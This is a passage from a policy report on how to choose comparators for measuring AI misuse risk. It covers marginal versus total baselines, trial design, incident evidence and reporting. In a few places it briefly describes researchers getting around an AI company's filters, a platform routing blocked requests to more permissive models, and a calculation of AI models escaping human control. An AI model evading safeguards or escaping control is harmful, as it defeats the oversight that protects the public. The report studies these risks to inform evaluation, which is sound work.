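- Attackers gain nothing from using both models. This is unlikely, because models have different strengths. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview was better at attacking browsers and GPT-5.5 was better at hacking puzzles.

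To see how much these conditions matter, suppose Company A and Company B have equally capable models. B's model has no working protections and gives an attacker a 7% chance of success. A's protections work, so an attacker with only A's model has a 2% chance, the same as with search. One hundred attackers each try once.

If all 100 know about B's model and can use it, an average of 7 succeed whether or not A keeps its protections. But if 40 of them know only A's model, an average of 5 succeed while A keeps its protections (60 × 7% + 40 × 2%) and 7 succeed once A removes them. Removing the protections therefore increases the average number of successful attacks by 40%, even though A's model is no more dangerous than one that was already available. If the other 60 can also raise their chance from 7% to 8% by combining the two models, the average rises to 7.6.

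The argument for matching is therefore most convincing for skilled, well-funded attackers, who will find the model with the weakest protections and can run it. It is much less convincing for the far larger number of people who would try something harmful only if a chatbot they already used made it easy. Companies designed many of their protections with those people in mind.

Matching can also become self-fulfilling. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies count competitors' expected models in the baseline as well as existing ones, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Suppose the best available model is at 2%, and two companies are each about to release a model at 7%. If each assumes that the other will go ahead, both find that their own model adds nothing, and both release. If each compares its model with what exists today, both find a 5-point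 increase and have a reason to stop.

### Why accidents and loss of control are different

One model can substitute for another in misuse because the attacker chooses which to use, but nobody makes that choice in an accident. A person who follows one chatbot's dangerous medical advice is no safer just because a different chatbot would have given the same advice to someone else.

Suppose Company A's chatbot seriously harms one in a million users a year through bad advice and has 200 million users, while Company B's harms one in 100,000 and has 50 million users. A harms 200 people and B harms 500, for a total of 700. If A relaxes its protections to B's level, it harms 2,000 people and the total rises to 2,500. This result would be the same even if all three conditions for misuse held perfectly, because accidents depend on how many people use each model. Williams and colleagues make the same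 point about chatbots that worsen mental illness or assist suicide attempts.

The risk of losing control over AI systems also grows with the number of systems. If each model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99% for two models and 9.6% for ten. If the models shared the same flaw and always failed in the same circumstances, the chance could stay close to 1%. But Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models could also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code. In that case, adding up the chances of escape would understate the expected harm.

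A company could reasonably use a competitor's open-weight model as one comparator for misuse, but not as an excuse for accidents or loss of control. None of the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote makes this distinction explicitly.

### Moving baselines in other industries

European transport regulators use a moving baseline that does not lead to risk creep. Their principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good", or GAMAB) requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues cite it as an example of marginal risk in an established industry and contrast it with the AI clauses. They find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

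GAMAB allows no worsening, so ten successive systems that each just pass leave the risk where it started, instead of multiplying it by 2.6. It also takes the state of the art as its standard, whereas an AI company may compare itself with the competitor that has the weakest protections. A new signalling system usually replaces the old one, while a new AI model adds to the open-weight models people have already downloaded. The comparison that Chen and colleagues recommend for an organisation replacing an existing process with AI is closer to the railway case, because the old process stops when the new one starts.

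Drug trials are a closer parallel to risk creep. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers test whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. A slightly worse drug can be worthwhile if it is cheaper or has fewer side effects. Suppose the existing drug cures 70% of patients, a placebo cures 50%, and regulators accept a drug that is up to 5 points worse. If each approved drug becomes the comparator for the next, the cure rate could fall to 65%, 60%, 55% and finally 50%. The fourth new drug would be no better than a placebo, even though every new drug had met the standard.

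Medical researchers call this "biocreep". They can prevent it by always comparing new drugs with the best established treatment, and by setting the permitted loss so that each new drug must keep a good part of the original drug's advantage over a placebo. The placebo corresponds to a pre-AI baseline. Researchers don't need to give it to every patient, but they need to know how much better than a placebo each new drug still is.

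Biosecurity offers some support for the AI companies' approach. Williams and colleagues note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes consider the added risk of one more to be fairly low. However, those laboratories are strictly regulated, so an outside body can refuse permission when there are too many, whereas AI developers mostly judge for themselves whether the risk they add is low.

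### Reporting both baselines

A company can resolve much of the dispute by reporting the risk against both baselines. A regulator worried about risk creep can then track the increase over search from one release to the next, while a company deciding whether to release a model can use the increase over the best open-weight model. They don't have to agree on which figure is the true marginal risk.

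Anthropic has moved partly in this direction. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, says that Anthropic's new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess both overall and marginal risk. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. If it decides to go ahead largely because its marginal risk is small, it needs approval from both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. If it considers the industry's total risk high, it must also publish what it knows about competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

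These rules make the marginal argument visible and harder to use casually, but they set no limit on the total risk beyond which a small marginal risk is no longer enough reason to continue. Few companies have stated such a limit in measurable terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies on how well they defined the risk they would accept, and all scored below 25%. Without a limit, a company could report a rising total every six months and keep releasing models.

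Companies could also disagree about what belongs in the post-AI baseline. An open-weight model that anyone can run clearly does. Less clear cases include a closed model that only skilled users can jailbreak, a model that a competitor has announced but not released, and an open-weight model that needs hardware most attackers cannot afford. Each choice changes the estimated marginal risk, and a company that wants a low estimate has a reason to include all three.

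The hardest case is when both figures are accurate but support opposite conclusions, as in the invented example. Someone still has to decide what to do about the open-weight model's 4-point lead over search. The developer of the new model did not cause that lead and cannot remove it, and the developer of the open-weight model cannot withdraw that model. Only someone with authority over more than one company, or over defences such as DNA screening and software repair, can reduce the lead.

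## Incidents and expert estimates, where there is no control group

When investigators find that a criminal used AI, they have no matching case without AI to compare it with. The incident alone doesn't show that the harm depended on AI, so someone has to estimate what would have happened without it. This is easier when unskilled people suddenly do something that used to require skill, as with the nonconsensual sexual images described earlier, and harder when the people involved were already skilled.

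### Five cases of biology research

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude, or tried to, for research that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic does not claim that any of them meant harm. It defines uplift as how much more harm people cause with AI than without it, and looks for it in the speed, scale and depth of their work. A trained virologist without Claude would still have a laboratory, colleagues, the published literature and other companies' models.

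In one case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how avian influenza adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined this work to two of its weakest models. The company judged that the models gave "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design", and that the research group probably had samples of the virus already. The number of messages shows how much the researcher used Claude, but not how much it helped.

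Another scientist used the stronger Claude Opus 5 to draft a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The draft covered the hypothesis, the experiments and the statistics. If writing it would otherwise have taken four weeks, and the research takes three years, Claude shortened the whole project by less than 3%. The saving would matter more if it led to more projects, but laboratories and funding also limit the number of projects.

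In a third case, the alternative to Claude was another chatbot. Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for work to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer then built a system that sent such requests to more permissive models. Claude's refusals protected the public only to the extent that those models were less useful. Claude later helped edit some of the group's research papers.

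The last two cases involved toxins and venoms. Claude helped more directly with the research, for example by redesigning toxins on a computer, and the filters mostly let this through because Anthropic had built them to stop novices from making known weapons. Claude may have added the most in these cases, but it is also hardest here to say what the scientists would have managed alone.

Anthropic could read the conversations but could not observe the laboratory work, so its statements about uplift are judgements, made by the company that sells the model. It does not present the cases as evidence of imminent threats. It concludes that researchers linked to certain states want its models and routinely get around its controls. The cases support that conclusion well without any counterfactual. They are a poor guide to newer models, since none involved Fable 5. Anthropic believes that Fable 5 could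 give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else", but it bases that belief on capability tests rather than on these cases.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's first statement, *Security Incident Update*, pointed to an engineer's compromised laptop and did not mention AI. Within a day, an expert called the theft the start of a "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*, 2026). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also blamed AI for making hacking "so much easier now" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026).

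Binance then published an incident report, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*:

1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer, but the hackers had learned who else worked with this engineer.
2. In September, the hackers posed as an employer and interviewed a second engineer, who downloaded a coding test containing malware.
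3. On 20 October, they used the infected computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. On 29 October, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and emptied the first five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that only the third step was new, and that the AI in it belonged to the victim. Of the other steps, Segal said that "none of it required a model". Binance's account fits this reading. Fake job interviews are a well-known technique, and experts had warned about North Korean ones for years, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*. (The FBI blames a North Korean group, and North Korea denies it.)

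But hackers can benefit from AI without needing it. These hackers may have used a chatbot to write the recruiter's messages or the malware more quickly, and Binance's timeline would look the same either way. Zhao could be right about hacking in general, but this theft is weak evidence that he is.

AI's contribution is on record only for the third step, and its size depends on a guess. If the hackers had an 80% chance of reaching the two developers' systems without the AI tool, the tool accounts for 20% of the expected loss, or about $1.3 billion. If they had only a 10% chance, it accounts for about $5.7 billion. The $1.3 billion figure is more plausible because the hackers had already spent four months on the attack and controlled one engineer's computer, but nobody has tested it.

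The theft also has a different comparator from most misuse studies, namely what would have happened if Binance had not had the tool or had given it fewer permissions. It is therefore better evidence about the risk of using AI inside a company than about the risk of releasing a model to the public.

### Before-and-after comparisons

When there is no control group, people often compare an incident with earlier ones. In April 2026, two cryptocurrency thefts netted almost $600 million. Nick Carlsen, an investigator at the forensics firm TRM Labs, told the Miami Herald that the attacks were so much more sophisticated that the hackers had very probably used AI. He was comparing them with earlier thefts by North Korean groups. The comparison gives reasonable grounds for suspicion, but hackers also improve through practice, recruit better people and choose different targets.

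Losses to hacks of decentralised finance (DeFi) reached $630 million in April, and a prominent security specialist declared the whole field unsafe. By July the attacks seemed to have ebbed, according to Cointelegraph's *Fears of AI-driven DeFi hack epidemic overstated for now* (2026), although AI had not become worse at hacking. A few large thefts make up most of the losses, so the total varies widely from month to month, and people tend to look for a cause just after it jumps. Binance alone then lost ten times April's total.

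Counting incidents that involve AI creates further problems. Suppose hackers make 1,000 attacks in each of two years, and AI doesn't help them at all:

- **AI use spreads.** The share of attacks in which hackers use AI rises from 10% to 60%, or from 100 attacks to 600.
- **Detection improves.** Investigators recognise the AI in 20% of those attacks in the first year and 40% in the second, so the number they know about rises from 20 to 240.
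- **Reporting changes.** Victims and AI companies publish half of the known cases in the first year and three quarters in the second, so the public record rises from 10 to 180.

The record shows 18 times as many AI attacks, although the number of attacks and the harm they did stayed the same. Anthropic's biology cases are a real example of changed reporting. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had previously published evidence that people might be misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. The public count from AI companies therefore rose from zero to five in one day, regardless of what scientists had been doing before.

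Databases built from the news, such as the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), have similar problems. One entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Cause Major Losses in Crypto Industry* (2026), links AI tools to more than $1.4 billion of losses because a news article did. Another, OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), is about AI preventing harm, so anyone using the number of entries to measure damage would have to read them first.

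Comparing with the past can also hide a real effect. If AI doubled the number of attempted scams while better filters stopped twice the share they did before, losses might not rise. Researchers would see no increase and could wrongly conclude that AI had not helped the scammers.

Researchers can remove some of these errors by also tracking a second crime that AI barely affects, but that victims detect and report in much the same way. If recorded phishing losses rise by 80% while losses from the second crime rise by 50%, phishing losses are 20% higher than the comparison predicts (1.8 ÷ 1.5 = 1.2). This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if losses from the two crimes would have grown at the same rate without AI. It also requires total losses rather than a count of cases labelled "AI", because that count rises as AI use spreads.

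### A model of nine kinds of cyberattack

Experts can estimate the counterfactual directly, but they often don't state it. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom believed that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or will within two to three years. The 70% includes both experts who think AI already increases the risk and experts who only expect it to, and "meaningfully" could mean 10% more risk or ten times as much.

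The cyber risk model that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 is much more explicit. For each kind of attack, they first estimated the factors in the risk formula (attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage), assuming that AI gives attackers negligible help. The data came from security companies, police, government agencies and the press. Experts then estimated each factor again, assuming that attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking tests. A computer drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them to get a distribution of yearly losses.

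The table shows how estimated losses changed with the best AI of late 2025. Attackers' ability runs from 1 (amateurs) to 5 (the most capable states).

| Attack | Attackers' level | Estimated risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 1 | Rose, by the largest factor |
| Data theft using bought passwords | 2 | Rose |
| Stealing passwords to sell | 2 | Rose |
| Overloading a company's servers | 3 | Rose |
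| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Rose |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Fell |
| Sabotage of small infrastructure sites | 4 | Rose |
| Sabotage of large infrastructure sites | 4 | Rose |
| Espionage | 5 | Fell |

The seven-in-nine result doesn't mean that AI makes most kinds of cyberattack worse, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The two falls are also doubtful. Both are estimates from language models standing in for experts, based partly on the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down.

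The falls also came partly from how these simulated experts expressed uncertainty. Suppose the baseline is a 90% chance of a $1 million loss and a 10% chance of a $50 million loss, which averages $5.9 million. If a simulated expert estimates that AI doubles the usual loss to $2 million but leaves out the rare $50 million loss, the average falls by two thirds. Murray and colleagues found that the range of losses narrowed in this way in both scenarios.

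Nine human experts also estimated the scenario of ransomware against small companies, and they mostly agreed with the simulated experts on the chances of success. The two groups disagreed about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues recommend against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They think comparisons between scenarios are more useful, though a single language model supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios, so its systematic errors could affect the ranking too.

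### How a wrong baseline spreads

Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims often hide successful attacks, so the baseline is largely guesswork. Suppose, for illustration, that the true baseline without AI is 100 attackers who each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $1 million of damage per success. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises all four numbers by 20%, the loss rises to about $104 million, because the four increases multiply and 1.2⁴ is about 2.07.

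Suppose researchers guess the number of attackers wrongly but get everything else right. The result depends on whether the experts describe AI's effect as a percentage ("20% more attackers") or as a number ("120 attackers").

| Guessed attackers without AI | Guessed loss without AI | Added by AI, if experts give a percentage | Added by AI, if experts give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $25 million | $27 million | $79 million |
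| 100 (correct) | $50 million | $54 million | $54 million |
| 250 | $125 million | $134 million | −$21 million |

If the baseline is wrong but AI's effect is given as percentage changes, the ratio stays correct at 2.07 and the added damage is wrong by the same factor as the baseline. If the estimates with AI are given as absolute numbers instead, the ratio is wrong too, and a baseline that is too high can make AI appear to reduce the risk. Errors in the guesses also multiply, so if all four were 30% too low, the baseline loss would be 76% too low.

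The experts in Murray and colleagues' study gave their estimates after seeing the baseline. One apparently ignored it and gave a figure only a third as large. The forecasters in the laboratory trial described earlier also set their baseline too high.

The choice of years also matters, because most of the baseline data covered roughly the previous two to three years, when criminals already had chatbots. Murray and colleagues argue that those models were too weak to help much. If the models did help, the baseline includes some of AI's effect and the estimated uplift is too small. For an attack that nobody attempts today, such as amateurs sabotaging a uranium plant, the baseline is zero, so the change cannot be expressed as a percentage increase.

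### Attempts, attackers and scale

These weaker kinds of evidence are still necessary because a trial can't measure whether AI leads more people to attempt attacks. The researchers decide how many people take part, who they are and what they attack. Binance's records cover some real attempts. According to Constantin, the company had stopped 57 suspected North Korea-linked threats in 2026. Several years of such records could show whether attempts are rising, but not whether AI is the reason.

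Incidents also reveal attackers whom no researcher could recruit. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen using Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. One rocket test appears to have failed, and the group came back to Claude within hours to ask why. Anthropic also found lone criminals and a political activist running hacking campaigns against many victims, and it thinks these campaigns would have needed several skilled people a year earlier. That is a before-and-after judgement with the weaknesses described above, but a trial that compares one novice with another would not have raised the possibility that one person can now do the work of several. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of a state's best hackers either.

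Scale is the easiest of the three to see in incident records. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A trial would count this case as one successful attack. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they didn't. That advantage builds up over months, so a five-hour exercise would miss it.

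It is harder to say how much of this scale is due to AI. The analytics firm Chainalysis found that scams using AI take 4.5 times as much money per case as other scams and generate nine times as many transactions, according to BeInCrypto's *AI Is 2x Better at Exploiting Smart Contract Flaws Than Catching Them*. This fits with AI letting scammers handle more victims at once. But large, well-organised gangs may have been the first to adopt AI, and they would have taken more money than small gangs even without it.

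## How to choose and report a comparator

A comparator should match what will happen if the decision goes the other way. A company that publishes a model's weights rejects the option of keeping them private, so it needs to know what attackers could do if the weights stayed private. Four steps lead from a decision to a comparator:

1. Name the decision and who takes it. "Is this model dangerous?" is not a decision, but "Should our company publish the weights in March?" is.
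2. For each option, write down which tools attackers would have and which defences they would face.
3. Use the rejected option as the comparator.
4. Before collecting any data, write down the result that would change the decision.

Drug researchers reason in much the same way. Guidance from the US drug regulator, *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (FDA, 2001), says that a control group shows what would have happened to patients without the new drug, or with another drug known to work. *The selection of comparators for randomized controlled trials of health-related behavioral interventions* (Freedland, 2019) reports the advice of an expert panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health. The panel advises researchers to choose the comparator that best serves the trial's main purpose, while also considering its limitations and any obstacles to using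 it.

The table applies the steps to four decisions. The results in the last column are invented.

| Decision | If they go ahead | If they don't (the comparator) | A result that would change the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer plans to release a model's weights | Attackers have the new model for good, without its protections | Attackers have today's open-weight models, plus whatever they can get from the new model through the company's servers | Attackers succeed at least 2 points more often with the new weights |
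| A developer plans to add safeguards to a closed model | Attackers face the new safeguards or switch to an open-weight model | Attackers face the present safeguards or switch to an open-weight model | The safeguards lower attackers' success by less than half a point |
| A government plans to fund defences | Attackers use the best AI they can get against better defences | Attackers use the same AI against today's defences | The defences prevent less damage than they cost |
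| A legislature plans to restrict a whole class of models | Attackers have search, models they have already downloaded and models from abroad | Attackers have every model in the class, including future ones | Attackers do almost as well with what the law leaves them |

In a trial of safeguards, participants must be free to give up on the closed model and use an open-weight one, as a real attacker would. If the researchers forbid this, the safeguards will look far more effective than they are.

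The value of a defence depends on how much of the total damage it would prevent, not on the newest model's marginal risk. In the invented example from the start of the report, attackers with the new model cause $70 million of damage a year, only $10 million more than they would with the open-weight model. If screening DNA orders halved the attackers' success rate, it would prevent $35 million of damage a year, because it works whichever model they use. A government that based its defence budget only on the $10 million would spend too little.

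The fourth step makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. A company that finds a 2-point increase can always think of a reason why 2 points is acceptable. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, therefore asks developers to report which results would have changed their conclusion and whether they recorded this beforehand, publicly or with a credible third party.

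The threshold also determines how large the trial must be. If 5% of people succeed without AI and the developer would act only on an increase of 30 percentage points, about 30 people per group are enough. If the developer would act on an increase of 5 percentage points, the trial needs more than ten times as many.

### One trial with three groups

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a new model. It recruits 1,500 novices for a harmless two-day task that stands in for part of an attack, and randomly assigns them to three groups of 500. All the participants can search the internet, but the AI features of search engines are blocked. The first group has only internet search, the second also has the best open-weight model, and the third has the new model instead. Neither model refuses requests.

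| Group | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Internet without AI | 25 of 500 | 5% |
| Best open-weight model | 50 of 500 | 10% |
| New model | 60 of 500 | 12% |

The same data give both marginal figures, as well as the contribution of the open-weight model:

| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New model and internet without AI | 7 points | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| New model and best open-weight model | 2 points | −1.9 to 5.9 |
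| Best open-weight model and internet without AI | 5 points | 1.7 to 8.3 |

A government tracking the total effect of AI would use the 7 points, and the company would use the 2 points.

Suppose the company had promised to withhold the weights unless it could rule out an increase of 5 points over the open-weight model. The interval reaches 5.9 points, so the company has to withhold them for now, even though the best estimate is only 2 points. If it repeated the trial with 840 people in each of those two groups and found the same rates, the interval would end just below 5 points and the company could release the weights.

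The group without AI also shows whether the trial could detect any help from AI. If two models produce the same success rate, they may be equally useful, or the task may be so hard that no tool makes a difference. The FDA guidance warns of the same problem in drug trials. If a trial could not have distinguished an effective drug from an ineffective one, finding that a new drug is no worse than an old one is not evidence that the new drug works. In this example, the open-weight group clearly did better than the group without AI, so the trial could detect a benefit.

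### The number of people and the cost

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Telling 5% from 10% takes 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 people per group. Telling 5% from 12% takes about 245 per group, and telling 10% from 12% takes about 3,800. Rates this low are realistic, since about 7% of the control group in Active Site's laboratory trial completed the core tasks.

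Adding the third group means recruiting 500 more people. If each costs $1,000 in pay and supervision, the total rises from $1 million to $1.5 million. Laboratory work is much more expensive, and Active Site's trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that price, another 500 people would cost $6.2 million, although the real figure would be lower because some costs don't grow with the number of participants. A three-group trial is still cheaper than two separate trials, which would need 2,000 people because each would need its own group using the new model.

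The groups don't have to be the same size. If the company put 300 people in the group without AI and 600 in each of the others, the interval for the 2-point difference would shrink from ±3.9 to ±3.5 points. The interval for the 7-point difference would widen only from ±3.4 to ±3.6.

A company that cannot afford any of this can measure an intermediate step that more people complete. If 40% complete a step without AI and 60% complete it with AI, about 95 people per group are enough to detect the difference. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend measuring such steps in long tasks. The result applies only to the step, so someone still has to estimate how much the step matters to the whole attack.

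### What practitioners say about control groups

Paskov and colleagues held their 16 interviews in July and August 2025. They had approached 53 people, and only one of those who agreed worked for an AI company, so the interviews provide little evidence about how companies run their own trials. The interviewees discussed 16 studies, seven of which concerned misuse. Only three studies had more than 1,000 participants. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the 16 studies, for reasons of security or commercial secrecy.

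The control groups in these studies had very different resources. Some could use only basic internet search or software without AI, while others could consult human experts or use alternative programs. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had code-completion tools before GitHub's Copilot, an AI coding assistant. A study of Copilot therefore measures its advantage over those tools, and a reader who assumes the comparison is with programmers who had no such tools will misread the result.

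Interviewees also found it hard to compare results over time. If researchers repeated a trial with the same people six months later, the participants would be more used to chatbots and would perform differently, even with the same model. One interviewee complained that people confuse how well people can use a model today and how well they could use it a few years after its release. A trial with untrained participants measures how well people can use it today. A company about to publish a model's weights also needs to know how well people could use it in later years, because they will keep learning to use the model after the company has lost control of it.

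Based on these interviews, Paskov and colleagues propose that researchers describe the technology or way of working that the AI displaces, and state the control condition and the baseline separately. Both should fit the decision or threshold the result will be used for. For common settings, such as academic research, they suggest that the field could agree on a standard set of tools for every control group. These proposals come from a small group of specialists, and nobody has yet tested whether they make studies easier to compare. But describing what the AI displaces takes almost no effort, and would have prevented several of the misreadings discussed earlier in this report.

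### Keeping AI out of the control group

Researchers can block chatbots on the network participants use. This works well for a task that people finish in one sitting, provided they hand in their phones. It works less well for a task that takes several weeks because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes, people can ask a chatbot in the evening and bring the answer back the next day.

Supplying laptops gives researchers more control, because they can restrict what the machines do and record how they are used. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted Chromebooks. Researchers can then check whether people followed the rules on that machine, but not what they did on their own devices. Participants may also pass on a chatbot's advice in conversation. Researchers can reduce this by scheduling the groups at different times.

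Researchers offer bonuses for success because a real attacker would be highly motivated, but a bonus also gives the control group more reason to cheat. Paying people for following the rules, as well as for succeeding, would weaken that incentive.

In an amnesty survey, participants can admit after the trial that they used AI, without losing any pay. The survey gives a minimum for how many did, since some people will still not confess. Dropping everyone who confesses can bias the result, because the people who cheat are not a random sample. Suppose that 5 of 100 people in a control group succeed, and 10 of those who are struggling turn to a chatbot and fail anyway. Dropping those 10 raises the group's success rate from 5% to 5.6% and lowers the AI's measured benefit, although the chatbot changed no one's result.

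*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines published in May, recommends a better method. The main analysis keeps everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, and a second analysis adjusts for those who broke the rules. In a simple version of the adjustment, researchers divide the measured difference by the difference in AI use between the groups:

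effect of using AI = (success rate of AI group − success rate of control group) ÷ (share of AI group using AI − share of control group using AI)

Suppose a new model raises the success rate from 5% to 12%, and everyone in the AI group uses it, but so do 20% of the control group. The control group's success rate rises to 6.4%, and the measured difference falls from 7 points to 5.6. Dividing 5.6 by 0.8 gives the correct 7 points.

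The adjustment assumes that the participants who cheated used the same model and gained as much from it as anyone else. If they had used the open-weight model instead, which adds only 5 points, the control group would have succeeded 6% of the time. The adjusted figure would then be 7.5 points, which is too high. Researchers therefore need to ask whether people used a model and which one.

The AI group's treatment can also change, because a company may update its model during the trial. One interviewee saw the same model begin to refuse many more requests while the team was preparing a study, and the team could no longer get the earlier version. If an update reaches the whole AI group at the same point in the work, the comparison with the control group remains fair, but the result describes a mixture of two versions. If some participants finish before the update and others start after it,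 they have in effect received different treatments.

To prevent the model from changing during a trial, researchers can have the provider promise to keep one version available throughout. If the model is open-weight, they can store their own copy. But models date quickly, so the longer the trial runs, the more outdated the tested version will be by the end.

### When people refuse to work without AI

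All of these remedies work only if people agree to join a group without AI. In its research on how much AI speeds up software development, METR (2026) found that many programmers no longer would. This speedup affects how fast AI companies can improve their own models.

In early 2025, METR ran an experiment in which experienced open-source developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without the option of using AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first experiment, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

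METR does not trust these figures to show how much AI now helps. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off, but it thinks developers declined mainly because they expected more from AI.

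Suppose, for example, that AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The average saving is 35%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks with the 60% saving from the experiment, the measured saving falls to about 27%. METR thinks its results probably understate the real benefit for this reason. In a study of risk, the same error would make the risk look smaller than it is.

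METR is considering several other designs, each with a drawback:

- Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept the rules, but they cost more per hour and leave out long projects.
- Fixed tasks, which the researchers choose, prevent developers from holding anything back. People can still decline to take part, and the tasks may not resemble their usual work.
- Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI also prevents people from holding back particular tasks. But it makes refusal to take part more likely, and it is worse at detecting an effect.

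Paskov and colleagues also mention comparing customers or offices that get a new tool early with those that get it later. Companies often stagger releases this way for practical reasons, so researchers can make the comparison during the delay without asking anyone to give anything up. This method suits studies of ordinary work much better than studies of weapons, and it measures the effect of the new tool on people who may already have older ones.

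Misuse trials have had less of this problem because the researchers set the task and most participants are novices with no established way of doing it. Trials with expert biologists or hackers may soon face the same resistance. The practical alternative is to give the control group a fixed older model instead of no AI. More people would accept that, but the trial would then measure the newer model's benefit over the older one. Estimates of AI's total effect would have to come from earlier trials that had a group without AI.

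### What to report

The May 2026 guidelines include a template for stating a result. It has places for the people and the task, the AI they could use, the size of the effect with its confidence interval, the alternative, the period and the limits of the finding. For the three-group trial, the statement might read:

> Among 1,500 novices attempting a two-day task in March 2026, access to the new model raised the success rate by 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 10.4) compared with internet search without AI, and by 2 points (−1.9 to 5.9) compared with the best open-weight model available that month. Applying this result to experts, longer tasks or later models would require further evidence.

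According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, researchers whose claim does not fit the template have probably concluded too much.

Readers also need some information that doesn't fit in a short statement. Taken together, the guidelines and *STREAM (ChemBio)* call for most of the following:

- the main outcome and the size of effect that would matter in practice, both fixed before the trial, and any later changes to them;
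- why the researchers chose this control condition;
- which websites and tools each group could use, and the exact version of each model, with its safeguards;
- the number of people and successes in each group;
- how the researchers checked that people followed the rules, and how many did not;
- how many people dropped out of each group;
- how long the developer's staff had to consider the results before the release;
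- who paid for the study, including any support from the company whose model it tested.

It also helps to describe the control condition both as planned and as it turned out. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, guidance from stroke researchers, recommends reporting both. The control group in an AI trial might be meant to use internet search without AI, but one person in five might use a chatbot anyway.

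STREAM's scoring system covers tests of models, and its advice on trials with people is in a preliminary appendix. The 33 guidelines deal only with randomised trials. They draw on established practice in medicine, psychology and economics, but researchers have not yet tested whether following them improves studies of AI.

The guideline to plan for a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05 needs care in studies of risk. The stricter level is meant to keep false findings from misleading a young field, but researchers then need about 730 people per group instead of 430 to have an 80% chance of detecting a real increase from 5% to 10%. If a developer applies the stricter level with only 430 per group, that chance falls to about 50%. The stricter level is reasonable for announcing that AI improves performance, but not for deciding that a model is safe, where the upper end of the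 confidence interval is more useful.

### Whether standard comparators fit real decisions

A standard comparator may not suit any decision if each decision needs its own. For example, giving control groups "2023-level" internet resources would make trials easier to compare with each other, but attackers in 2026 are not limited to those resources, and a company cannot return them to 2023 conditions by withholding a model.

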